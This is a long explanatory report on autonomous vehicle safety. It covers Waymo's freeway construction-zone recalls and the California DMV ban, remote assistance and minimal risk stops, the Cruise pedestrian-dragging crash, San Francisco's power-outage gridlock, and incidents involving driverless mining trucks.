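The Interstate 280 incident involved a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that a crew can clear something from the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break but staying behind the police anyway. The Waymo drove past the slowed traffic, and several officers had to block it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

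The June update had improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break on an open freeway may have no cones or signs, so the improvement might never have been triggered.

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November but became public only on 17 November, which is why some reports seem to date it a week late. It bars Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a human driver on any California freeway. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, and announced it the next day. At the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

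It is hard to tell from the counts whether the June fix helped. In the spring, 13 cars entered closed zones in 38 days, and in the autumn there were 11 incidents in 40 days. The fleet was larger in the autumn, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Numbers this small could differ by chance, and both periods start with an incident, which makes both rates look higher than they were.

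It is unclear whether these incidents are all one kind of failure, which matters because Mobileye's answer to the heavy tail depends on fixing a whole class of failures at once. "Freeway construction zone" is an easy class to name, and if it is the right one, the June fix didn't work for all of it. But the Phoenix cars missed signs at a ramp, the Bay Area cars drove between cones, and the car on Interstate 280 didn't respond properly to moving police cars. If these are three separate classes, each repair could have worked and each later failure could have been new. The differences hardly matter to workers in construction zones, and the DMV counted the incursions into those zones as one recurring problem.

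### How often it happened, and how testing could miss it

In March 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have covered about 23 million miles in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Only some of those miles were on freeways, because Waymo offered freeway service in five of the 15 metropolitan areas where it runs driverless rides (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The estimates below assume that 10% to 25% of the miles were on freeways. The fleet had probably grown since March, which would make the true rates somewhat lower.

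| Assumed freeway share of all miles | Freeway miles in 40 days | Freeway miles per incident | Chance that a 100,000-mile freeway test has no incident | Chance that a 1-million-mile freeway test has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | About 210,000 | 62% | 1% |
| 25% | 5.7 million | About 520,000 | 82% | 15% |

A short road test of new software would therefore probably miss the failure. A long test would probably catch it, but only if the driving resembled that in the later service, and it might differ for several reasons.

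These incidents don't seem to have happened at a constant rate. Waymo's account of the first recall starts on 11 April, about five months after public freeway service began, and lists 13 cars in just over five weeks. Waymo also mentioned "other events" that it didn't list, so there may have been more incidents over the winter than the account shows. But if crews close more lanes in some months than others, or if a software update changed how the cars behaved, a test in a quiet period could run for a long time without revealing the problem. The formula in the section on mileage doesn't account for this because it assumes a constant rate.

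If the person at the wheel of a supervised test car steers away before the car reaches the cones, the log shows a takeover instead of an entry into a closed lane. Engineers then have to judge whether the car would have gone in.

Simulation avoids that problem, but testers have to build the right scene. In the table of penalties, the car with a closed-lane penalty of 5 stays out of the closed lane whenever the open lane is clear. It would pass a thousand tests that varied the cone spacing, lighting and signs but kept the open lane clear. It fails only when another hazard makes the closed lane look safer. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* describes this sort of combination of ordinary conditions.

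Proving that a repair works takes even longer. At the autumn rate of 11 incidents in 40 days, the whole fleet would need about 11 days without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that new software was better. One hundred test cars on the same mix of trips would need about 16 months. If they drove only on freeways, they would still need between seven weeks and four months. Waymo began installing the June update 29 days after the May incidents, so it must have relied mostly on simulation and other evidence that the fix would work.

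### Why California acted without a crash

Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused a collision or injury. According to Potter, it called them "largely isolated incidents", and Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes it describing the recalls as "standard steps". Waymo can also cite its low rate of injury crashes.

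The DMV based its decision on the danger to people in the closed lanes. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where construction workers, vehicles and equipment were present (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo. Rules that California adopted in April let the DMV restrict the cars' freeway driving without restricting their other driving.

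The DMV's case is stronger on this point, because 11 incidents without a collision are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if one entry in five ended in a crash, there would be about a 9% chance of 11 in a row without one. Waymo's injury record doesn't show whether it is safe either, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

Mistakes are more serious at higher speeds. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 70 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 16 metres from 50 km/h. Remote advice also works less well, since a car at 65 mph travels about 290 metres in ten seconds.

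The DMV will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo can't gather that evidence by running driverless cars on California's freeways, so it will have to rely on supervised driving, closed courses and simulation. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

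### School buses, floods and a hidden police officer

The freeway notices are two of the six recalls that Waymo filed in 2025 and 2026.

| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers | Software update, finished in December 2024 |
| December 2025 | About 3,000 | Setting off too early near stopped school buses | Software update |
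| May 2026 | About 3,800 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps, as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update and operational changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips while Waymo develops a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped when an officer directs traffic | Software update, finished on 6 November |

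The first involved at least seven low-speed crashes and no injuries. The school buses, the floods and the officer show three other ways a repair can be difficult.

The school-bus problem continued after the repair. By late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases in which a Waymo illegally passed a stopped bus. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of them came after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, the district wrote in a letter that appears in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had stopped driving at the times the district had requested.

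Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then set off again before it had switched off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. Since these cars had responded to the bus, they apparently needed to stay stopped until the signal ended rather than get better at detecting buses. Waymo mentions in the same passage that it designed the system not to hold up priority vehicles, which suggests that two goals may have conflicted, as they did in the construction zones.

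That could also explain why the Austin district's attempt to help with training, which Koopman describes, didn't solve the problem. More examples of buses would help a car that didn't recognise them, but might do little for one whose priorities were wrong.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 update had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. This doesn't prove that the software got worse, because a larger fleet passes more buses, but few violations would have occurred if the update had fixed the whole class of failures.

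Federal investigators are looking at other incidents near schools. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining a January 2026 case in which Waymos illegally passed a stopped school bus. The board and NHTSA are investigating a crash that month in which a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

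Waymo first responded to flooded roads by changing where and when its cars drove. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads a car might detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. NHTSA (2026) wrote that every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April, the day of the incident.

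Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) in this way is quick because Waymo doesn't have to teach the car anything new. But it keeps cars out of floodwater only if Waymo knows where the water is, or will be, before a car gets there. In May Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. The freeway halt is easier to enforce because the locations of freeways are fixed.

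In the officer case, the car did not retain an officer's signal to stop. On 8 May 2026, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection when an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

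The car had recognized the signal but stopped obeying it when the officer disappeared from view. A human driver knows that the instruction still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. A rule to stay stopped until the officer waves the car on would have prevented this crash, but it would leave the car blocking the road if the officer finished and left. The software has to infer whether an officer it can't see is still directing traffic. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash.

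## Stopping safely and asking a person for help

Driving software sometimes can't tell what a situation requires, as when a lorry hides the officer directing traffic. Instead of guessing, it can bring the car to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a suitable place, or ask a person for advice over the mobile network. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, advises in its best-practice guide that a vehicle that meets circumstances beyond its design should head for a minimal risk condition and can also request remote assistance (AVSC, 2023).

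### What happens in each case

A broken sensor, a lost connection, a collision or a scene the software can't interpret can trigger a stop. The software then either stops the car in its lane or drives it to a shoulder or kerb, using whatever equipment still works. Afterwards, somebody has to restart the car or fetch it.

Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE's definition of a "minimal risk condition" requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, a vehicle can meet this definition even when some other response might have been safer.

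Remote assistance works roughly as follows at Waymo, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026):

1. The car's software meets an ambiguous scene and sends a question.
2. A dispatch system passes it to a free helper with a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The helper looks at live video from the car and answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
4. The software compares the advice with what its sensors show, then follows, delays or rejects it.
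5. The helper goes back into the pool and does not keep watching that car.

The software stays in control of the vehicle throughout, and Waymo says its software resolves most requests for help before anyone answers. Motional's software has usually worked out several plans before it asks a person to pick one, according to the company's *Smart Choices*.

### How software judges its own uncertainty

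Both answers depend on the software detecting that it is in trouble. The simplest signal is the confidence of its neural networks. A network that labels objects gives each possible label a raw score. A standard formula called softmax converts the scores into percentages by raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a network has three labels and the camera shows a person in a yellow raincoat. The network was trained on yellow signs but no yellow coats, like the early system that Koopman's team tested.

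| | Road sign | Pedestrian | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for a yellow coat | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Scores for a brighter yellow coat | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence | 99.7% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

The brighter coat is further from anything in the training data, yet the network is more confident in the wrong answer. The percentages only compare the labels with one another. They must add up to 100 even when no label fits, and they don't measure whether the training data included anything similar.

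Developers can check that the answers a network gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. This works for common scenes, but it can miss failures in rare ones. Suppose a network is 99% confident in a million scenes and wrong in 10,000 of them. If testers add 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and the network gets all 100 wrong at the same confidence, its error rate rises only from 1% to 1.01%.

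A better method is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, though networks trained on the same recordings can miss the same cases. Another method is a detector for unusual inputs, which might catch a kangaroo but could miss a worker holding a stop sign, since every object in that scene is ordinary. Koopman calls knowing when to ask "far from a solved problem", because learned systems tend to be over-confident in the cases where they need help.

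Some useful signs that a car needs help don't depend on a network's confidence in its own output. The camera and lidar data may conflict, the road may not match the stored map, or the wheels may slip when they shouldn't. A near-tie between two plans, such as the penalties of 8 and 7 in the closed-lane example, is another good reason to ask a person. On a freeway, though, the person's answer might come too late.

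### Time and distance on a freeway

Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph has a clear view for 300 metres when its software flags a row of cones it can't interpret. The car needs about 70 metres to stop, so it can drive for 230 metres before braking. That gives a helper just under eight seconds to receive the question, understand the scene and reply.

Network delay uses up little of that. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, so the car travels at most 15 metres during a round trip. The helper's thinking takes longer. Waymo puts the average wait for an answer, including the delay, at "a matter of seconds", while Koopman thinks a complicated scene could take tens of seconds to understand.

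| Time until the answer arrives | Clear view needed at 25 mph | Clear view needed at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 45 metres | 160 metres |
| 10 seconds | 120 metres | 360 metres |
| 30 seconds | 350 metres | 940 metres |

The car could start slowing as soon as it sends the question. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, would give the helper about 14 seconds and stop the car after 210 metres, but would leave it standing in a lane of moving traffic. A driver coming up behind at 65 mph who takes a second and a half to react needs about 115 metres to stop, and some drivers will need more because they are looking at their phones.

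Waymo says its cars' requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions in real time. Aurora requires its driverless freeway trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. That is the right requirement, but it means that on a freeway the helper can't make up for a car that can't stop safely by itself.

Waymo has built a tool for moving a car stuck in the lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained helper can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, so 20 metres would take about 22 seconds. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. The letter doesn't mention a way to move a car stranded in a middle lane.

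### Where a stop is safe

The same stop can be harmless or deadly depending on the road.

| Where the vehicle stops | Main danger or cost of staying there | How soon somebody needs to move it |
|---|---|---|
| Private haul road | Other trucks wait and production falls | When convenient, if the site can hold other traffic |
| City street | Blocked buses, and drivers swerving around it | Within minutes |
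| Live freeway lane | Traffic arriving at 65 mph | At once |
| Railway crossing | A train that can't steer round it | Before the next train |
| In front of an ambulance | A patient waits longer | At once |

Mine operators can let a driverless truck stop wherever it loses radio contact because they control everything else on the road. Nobody has that control on a public freeway, and in October 2025 a stopped Waymo led to a crash near the Golden Gate Bridge even though no vehicle touched it.

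A railway crossing is the clearest case where stopping is the wrong response. A train at 80 km/h that slows at 0.3 metres per second squared travels more than 800 metres before it stops, so its driver may see a car on the tracks too late to avoid hitting it. If the car's software becomes uncertain halfway across, the car should finish crossing. Ideally, the software should resolve the uncertainty before the car reaches the tracks, by waiting until there is room for the whole car on the far side.

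Blocking an ambulance is harder to plan for, because a spot that was suitable when the car stopped may be on an emergency route ten minutes later. On 1 March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). After a car reaches a minimal risk condition, a person or software therefore needs to keep checking that the spot is still suitable.

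### What a remote helper needs

Koopman argues that robotaxis are not currently viable without remote helpers, except within very narrow limits. In his view their safety depends on four conditions:

- The vehicle has to know when to ask.
- The helper has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request.
- The helper needs enough time, and enough control over the vehicle, to resolve the problem.
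- Since helpers will sometimes be wrong in ways the software can't correct, the company has to keep dangerous mistakes rare through training, monitoring and other safeguards.

A crash, a school bus and a power cut have each tested some of these.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi also hit her, then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned.

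| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead while the robotaxi is accelerating towards it |
| −2.9 | The Nissan, in the next lane, hits her at 21.7 mph in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classes the collision as a side impact |
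| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound; it is already moving |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

She survived with severe injuries. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so the failure was a weakness in what the system could do, which ISO 21448 covers. The software followed a rule that makes sense after a scrape along the side, which is to get out of the traffic, but a car that has hit a person who may be underneath should stay where it is.

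Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) shows that the company's software chose between these responses based on details such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The choice of minimal risk condition therefore relied on perception that had just failed. The software had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact, and afterwards it didn't recognise her legs, although they were in view of a side camera throughout.

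A much cruder check stopped the car. Her body was resisting the car's movement, which made one front wheel spin, and the software treated the slip as a mechanical problem. Without that check, the car could have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the robotaxi alerted its remote centre but didn't wait for a reply. It moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The remote staff had information the software lacked, because they saw the pedestrian on the bonnet in the collision video and heard the bumps. Holding still for five or ten seconds on a street with a 25 mph limit would have had almost no downside, and would have given a helper time to keep the car there.

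Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would have stayed still in this crash. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the mileage formula, a company would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was lower. A rule that a car stays still after hitting a person until a helper has looked would work without all that driving, provided the software detects that it has hit somebody.

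A similar sequence occurred when a Waymo hit the child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote helper called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This was an easier scene because the child got up and walked to the pavement. Waymo also told Senator Markey in a letter that it designs its cars to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without" a helper's confirmation, but it didn't explain how a car first makes sure that nobody is trapped.

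### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a human helper, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past the bus, and then the helper answered "No". The Waymo passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. According to the NTSB, six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

In this case, the car asked for help and could safely wait. The helper either misread the scene or got an out-of-date view of it, and nothing caught the mistake. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, uses the case to question their assurance that the software would ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the question of whether the helper held an American driving licence, because about half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines. But the NTSB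 says this helper was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the error.

The companies' assurance holds for some advice. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into it, which its sensors could detect. The software had asked about the bus because it was unsure, so the sensors couldn't check that answer in the same way.

Waymo could ask two helpers and let the car go only if both said "No", since a wrong "No" could kill a child and a wrong "Yes" would only cause a short wait. If each helper were wrong once in 100 times, independently of the other, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice, both would be looking at the same video of the car driving past the bus, so the gain would be smaller. The company would also need more staff.

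All the companies that answered Senator Markey describe remote assistance as advice to software that does the driving. Tesla also lets its staff drive a stuck car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, and the auditor TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's practices fit the industry's definition of remote assistance.

In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman agrees that nobody overseas is steering these cars. But he argues that a person who decides whether a light is red or a bus can be passed is doing part of the driving. The Austin case supports him, because the helper's "No" determined whether the car would break the law, even though the software controlled the wheels.

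### Seventy helpers and a power cut

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives the latest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, though not all the vehicles are on the road at once. Waymo declined to give Senator Markey the ratio, calling it confidential. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, so the fleet has grown and the ratio has probably changed.

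None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles ask for help, but we can estimate the maximum rate for Waymo from its staffing. With 70 helpers on duty and 4 million miles driven a week, each helper covers about 340 miles an hour. If each request took a helper 30 seconds, Waymo's helpers could handle at most one request every three miles. The real rate is presumably far lower, since helpers need spare time for busy periods.

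On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for the answer, a precaution Waymo had adopted when its fleet was small.

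Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had ordinary causes such as traffic, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

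A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose 70 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 160 the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting and a new request takes nearly three minutes to reach a helper. The backlog would eventually level off, because waiting cars don't send more requests, but by then hundreds of cars would be standing in the road.

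*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one disabled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. The agency admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut.

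Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 pm, but the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm. The cars were still on the streets after the suspension because they had to park or return to a depot. Waymo knows of 62 cases in which its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car.

Requesting help from a person before crossing a dark junction is cautious and reasonable for one car. It became a hazard because hundreds of cars did it on the same evening. A company testing cars one at a time would have missed the problem, because each request would have succeeded.

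Waymo has since added alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. That should help in the next power cut, though with fewer human checks at each junction. These changes would help less in an earthquake, when cars might need help with rubble, fallen wires or closed bridges, and the mobile network might fail as well. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can still find a place to pull over, but thousands of cars doing so at once could block the routes that ambulances need. The San Francisco agencies want regulators to make companies write emergency plans and test them in joint exercises.

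A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires robotaxi companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. That month, Waymos were stranded in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic. Their batteries had run out, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026), so no remote helper could have moved them, and tow trucks had to take several away.

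## How a mine keeps edge cases out

A mining company controls its haul roads, so it can prevent many of the confusing situations that a robotaxi would have to interpret or ask a person about. It builds and maps the roads, decides who may enter, and can require every vehicle to carry a tracker.

### One load, from pit to dump

An autonomous haulage system consists of driverless mine trucks and their digital map, radio network and control room. Suppose an empty truck is driving to an excavator at the bottom of an open pit.

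Surveyors measure the pit, and control-room staff draw haul lanes on the resulting map. Each truck finds its position by satellite and steers along its lane on the map, so it doesn't need paint, signs or cones to follow the road. When workers need a patch of ground for an inspection or repair, they lock it on the map and the driverless trucks stay out.

The control system reserves a stretch of lane ahead of each driverless truck, and no other driverless truck can enter it until the first has moved on. The reservation has to be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance. Two driverless trucks therefore never have to work out which goes first at a junction.

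Bulldozers, pickups, graders (which smooth the road) and water carts (which spray it to keep dust down) still have drivers. Each broadcasts its position and has a screen showing the lanes that nearby driverless trucks have reserved. The system draws a safety bubble around each one, and a truck slows or stops if a bubble touches its lane, even when the other vehicle is hidden behind a stockpile. A vehicle without a tracker may enter only with an escort that has one.

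The truck reverses to a loading point at the excavator. This area changes constantly because the excavator moves, a bulldozer clears spilled rock, and the system generates new lanes as needed.

On the way out, the loaded truck scans its lane with lidar and radar for anything the map and trackers have missed. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis, describes a mine where the trucks could detect an object but couldn't distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle without a tracker. They stopped for all three, and a person had to decide whether they could go on. Finally, the truck reverses to a tipping point on the map, empties its load and receives its next assignment.

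| Layer | Edge cases it removes | What a public road would need |
|---|---|---|
| Map that staff can edit | Unclear lanes and unmarked closures | Road crews reporting every change before they make it |
| Reserved stretch of lane | Disputes over who goes first | Every road user obeying one controller |
| Trackers on staffed vehicles | Vehicles hidden by a bend or a stockpile | A tracker on everyone and everything that moves |
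| Control of entry | Children, cyclists and drivers who don't know the rules | Closing the road to the public |
| Obstacle detection | Some of what the other layers miss, such as a fallen rock | Nothing new, since robotaxis already have it |

A city could copy part of the first layer. If highway departments had published every planned lane closure in machine-readable form, Waymo's cars might have avoided some of the closed freeway lanes. But the problem would return whenever a crew put out cones without reporting them. The reserved lanes and the trackers work only if almost everyone takes part, which isn't realistic on a street open to pedestrians.

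Obstacle detection can be cruder in a mine than in a city, because an unnecessary stop usually costs only some production.

### The order of controls

Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum drew up its 2015 code of practice with mine operators and equipment makers. The code isn't law, but courts can use it as evidence of what the industry knew about a hazard. The department advises mines to choose controls that remove a risk over controls that depend on people following procedures. Its suggestions for driverless machines run roughly in this order:

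1. Avoid the risk, for example by stopping work in bad weather.
2. Separate people from the machines, for example by giving staff who aren't involved another route.
3. Restrict access to certain areas and functions to authorised people.
4. Reduce the harm by lowering speeds or changing the route.
5. Make the system fail to a safe state, so that if part of it breaks, the machines shut down in a condition unlikely to hurt anyone.

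The department also expects a driverless operation to be at least as safe as a staffed one even when its communications fail.

The code's drafters held a workshop in 2014 with the committee writing ISO 17757, the international safety standard for driverless mining and earth-moving machines, to keep the two documents consistent. ISO 17757 defines an autonomous operating zone as the area where machines are allowed to drive themselves. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020), a guideline for mines in New South Wales, uses this definition. The regulator asks mines to control entry to and exit from the zone, which keeps people out and stops the machines from leaving.

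People still have to work inside the zone. They inspect the ground, repair roads and broken-down trucks, and change shifts on the staffed machines. The regulator warns that a driverless machine could kill several people if it hit a group, so it wants mines to identify and regularly check the few controls that prevent this.

A robotaxi company can copy the first and last steps. Waymo has paused service because of floods, and its cars try to find a safe place to stop. But it can slow its cars only as much as surrounding traffic allows, and it can't separate them from other road users or choose who those users are.

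### A junction that existed only in the computer

In August 2014, a driverless truck hit a staffed water cart at a Western Australian mine. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state's workplace-safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes the collision. During a night shift, a control-room operator directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to reach an excavator. The loop and the intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers how the driverless trucks would use it.

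The water cart was coming the other way. A screen in the cart could show the truck's path, but the driver wasn't fully aware of where the truck was going and swerved too late. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time after it detected the cart. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

A vehicle travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to respond and then brakes at a rate *a* covers a distance of:

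*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Suppose the truck takes one second to respond and brakes at 3 metres per second squared on dry dirt and 1.5 on wet dirt. A 10% downhill slope reduces either rate by about 1. These are rough assumptions, not measurements from the crash.

| Road | Braking rate (m/s²) | Stopping distance at 40 km/h | Stopping distance at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and level | 3.0 | 32 metres | 11 metres |
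| Dry, 10% downhill | 2.0 | 42 metres | 13 metres |
| Wet and level | 1.5 | 52 metres | 16 metres |
| Wet, 10% downhill | 0.5 | 135 metres | 36 metres |

On a dry, level road, the truck takes 4.7 seconds to stop. A water cart approaching at 30 km/h covers 39 metres in that time, so if the cart doesn't brake, the truck must start braking when they are about 70 metres apart to avoid a collision. But the truck doesn't need to brake for a cart in the oncoming lane until it is about to cross that lane, and by then the gap may be much less than 70 metres.

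Obstacle detection therefore couldn't make up for the missing junction markings. Mines later gained software that predicts where a staffed vehicle is heading, so a truck can slow down earlier. The 2015 code lists "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground" among the risks mines should consider.

### Rain on a road the trucks couldn't read

On 16 March 2019, after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, an empty driverless truck lost traction, left its lane and collided with a loaded one. The trade site Mining Technology gives their speeds as 14 and 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt because nobody was working nearby.

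Stopping work in bad weather, the first control in the code, would have prevented this. According to Mining Technology, Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mine safety, said BHP had not limited the trucks' speed for the unexpected rain. His department ordered the mine to make improvements. The code was of limited help because it mentions bad weather but has no specific advice on heavy rain.

A human driver who sees the road turning dark and slippery slows down and warns others by radio. Pascoe found that the driverless trucks couldn't detect a wet road. They relied on traction control, and on staff to draw low-speed zones on the map. Fully Loaded, an Australian trucking publication, quotes the department as saying that "it is critical that local conditions are verified" by the people who control the trucks, some of whom work in Perth, far from the mines.

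Controllers may be too busy to notice problems. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, quote a controller who told Pascoe that one person looked after about 25 trucks on average. They also cite a study in which some controllers went six hours without a break.

The fail-safe response can be dangerous on a wet road. Pascoe found that trucks stopped immediately when they lost the radio network, which often made them slide out of their lanes. In the early days, trucks also braked abruptly when they entered a 20 km/h zone at 60 km/h, so a speed limit meant to prevent slides could cause one.

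In July 2017, a truck lost traction at 47 km/h on a curved 7-degree ramp that staff had apparently overwatered. It slowed to 9 km/h in about five seconds, then left its path, braked as hard as it could, and stopped four seconds later against the bank of earth at the edge of the road. In those last seconds it slowed at only about 0.6 metres per second squared, close to the worst row in the table. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking is always the best response to a slide.

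### Trucks that moved when people thought they couldn't

Stopped trucks can be dangerous too, because people have to approach them. In December 2019, a trailer that provided radio coverage failed at a Western Australian mine and two driverless trucks stopped. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, staff thought the trucks had lost contact and couldn't restart, so they sent two operators to drive them away. They also gave instructions to switch off the other vehicles in the area.

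In fact, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because staffed vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles kept the trucks from moving. When someone switched off the last of these vehicles, its bubble disappeared. Both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

A truck waiting for a water cart should start again once the cart has gone, but the system treated a vehicle that someone had switched off as one that had left. The trucks were in "exception mode", a temporary stop, when they should have been suspended before anyone approached. The operators didn't notice the lights on the trucks that showed this mode, and the trucks couldn't detect a person about to climb aboard. Like the Cruise robotaxi, they moved off while a person was in danger that the software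 hadn't recognised.

Several other accidents happened during recovery or maintenance, or after a lost connection:

- In October 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it up a ramp into the path of a driverless one. The restarted truck hadn't yet begun broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver.
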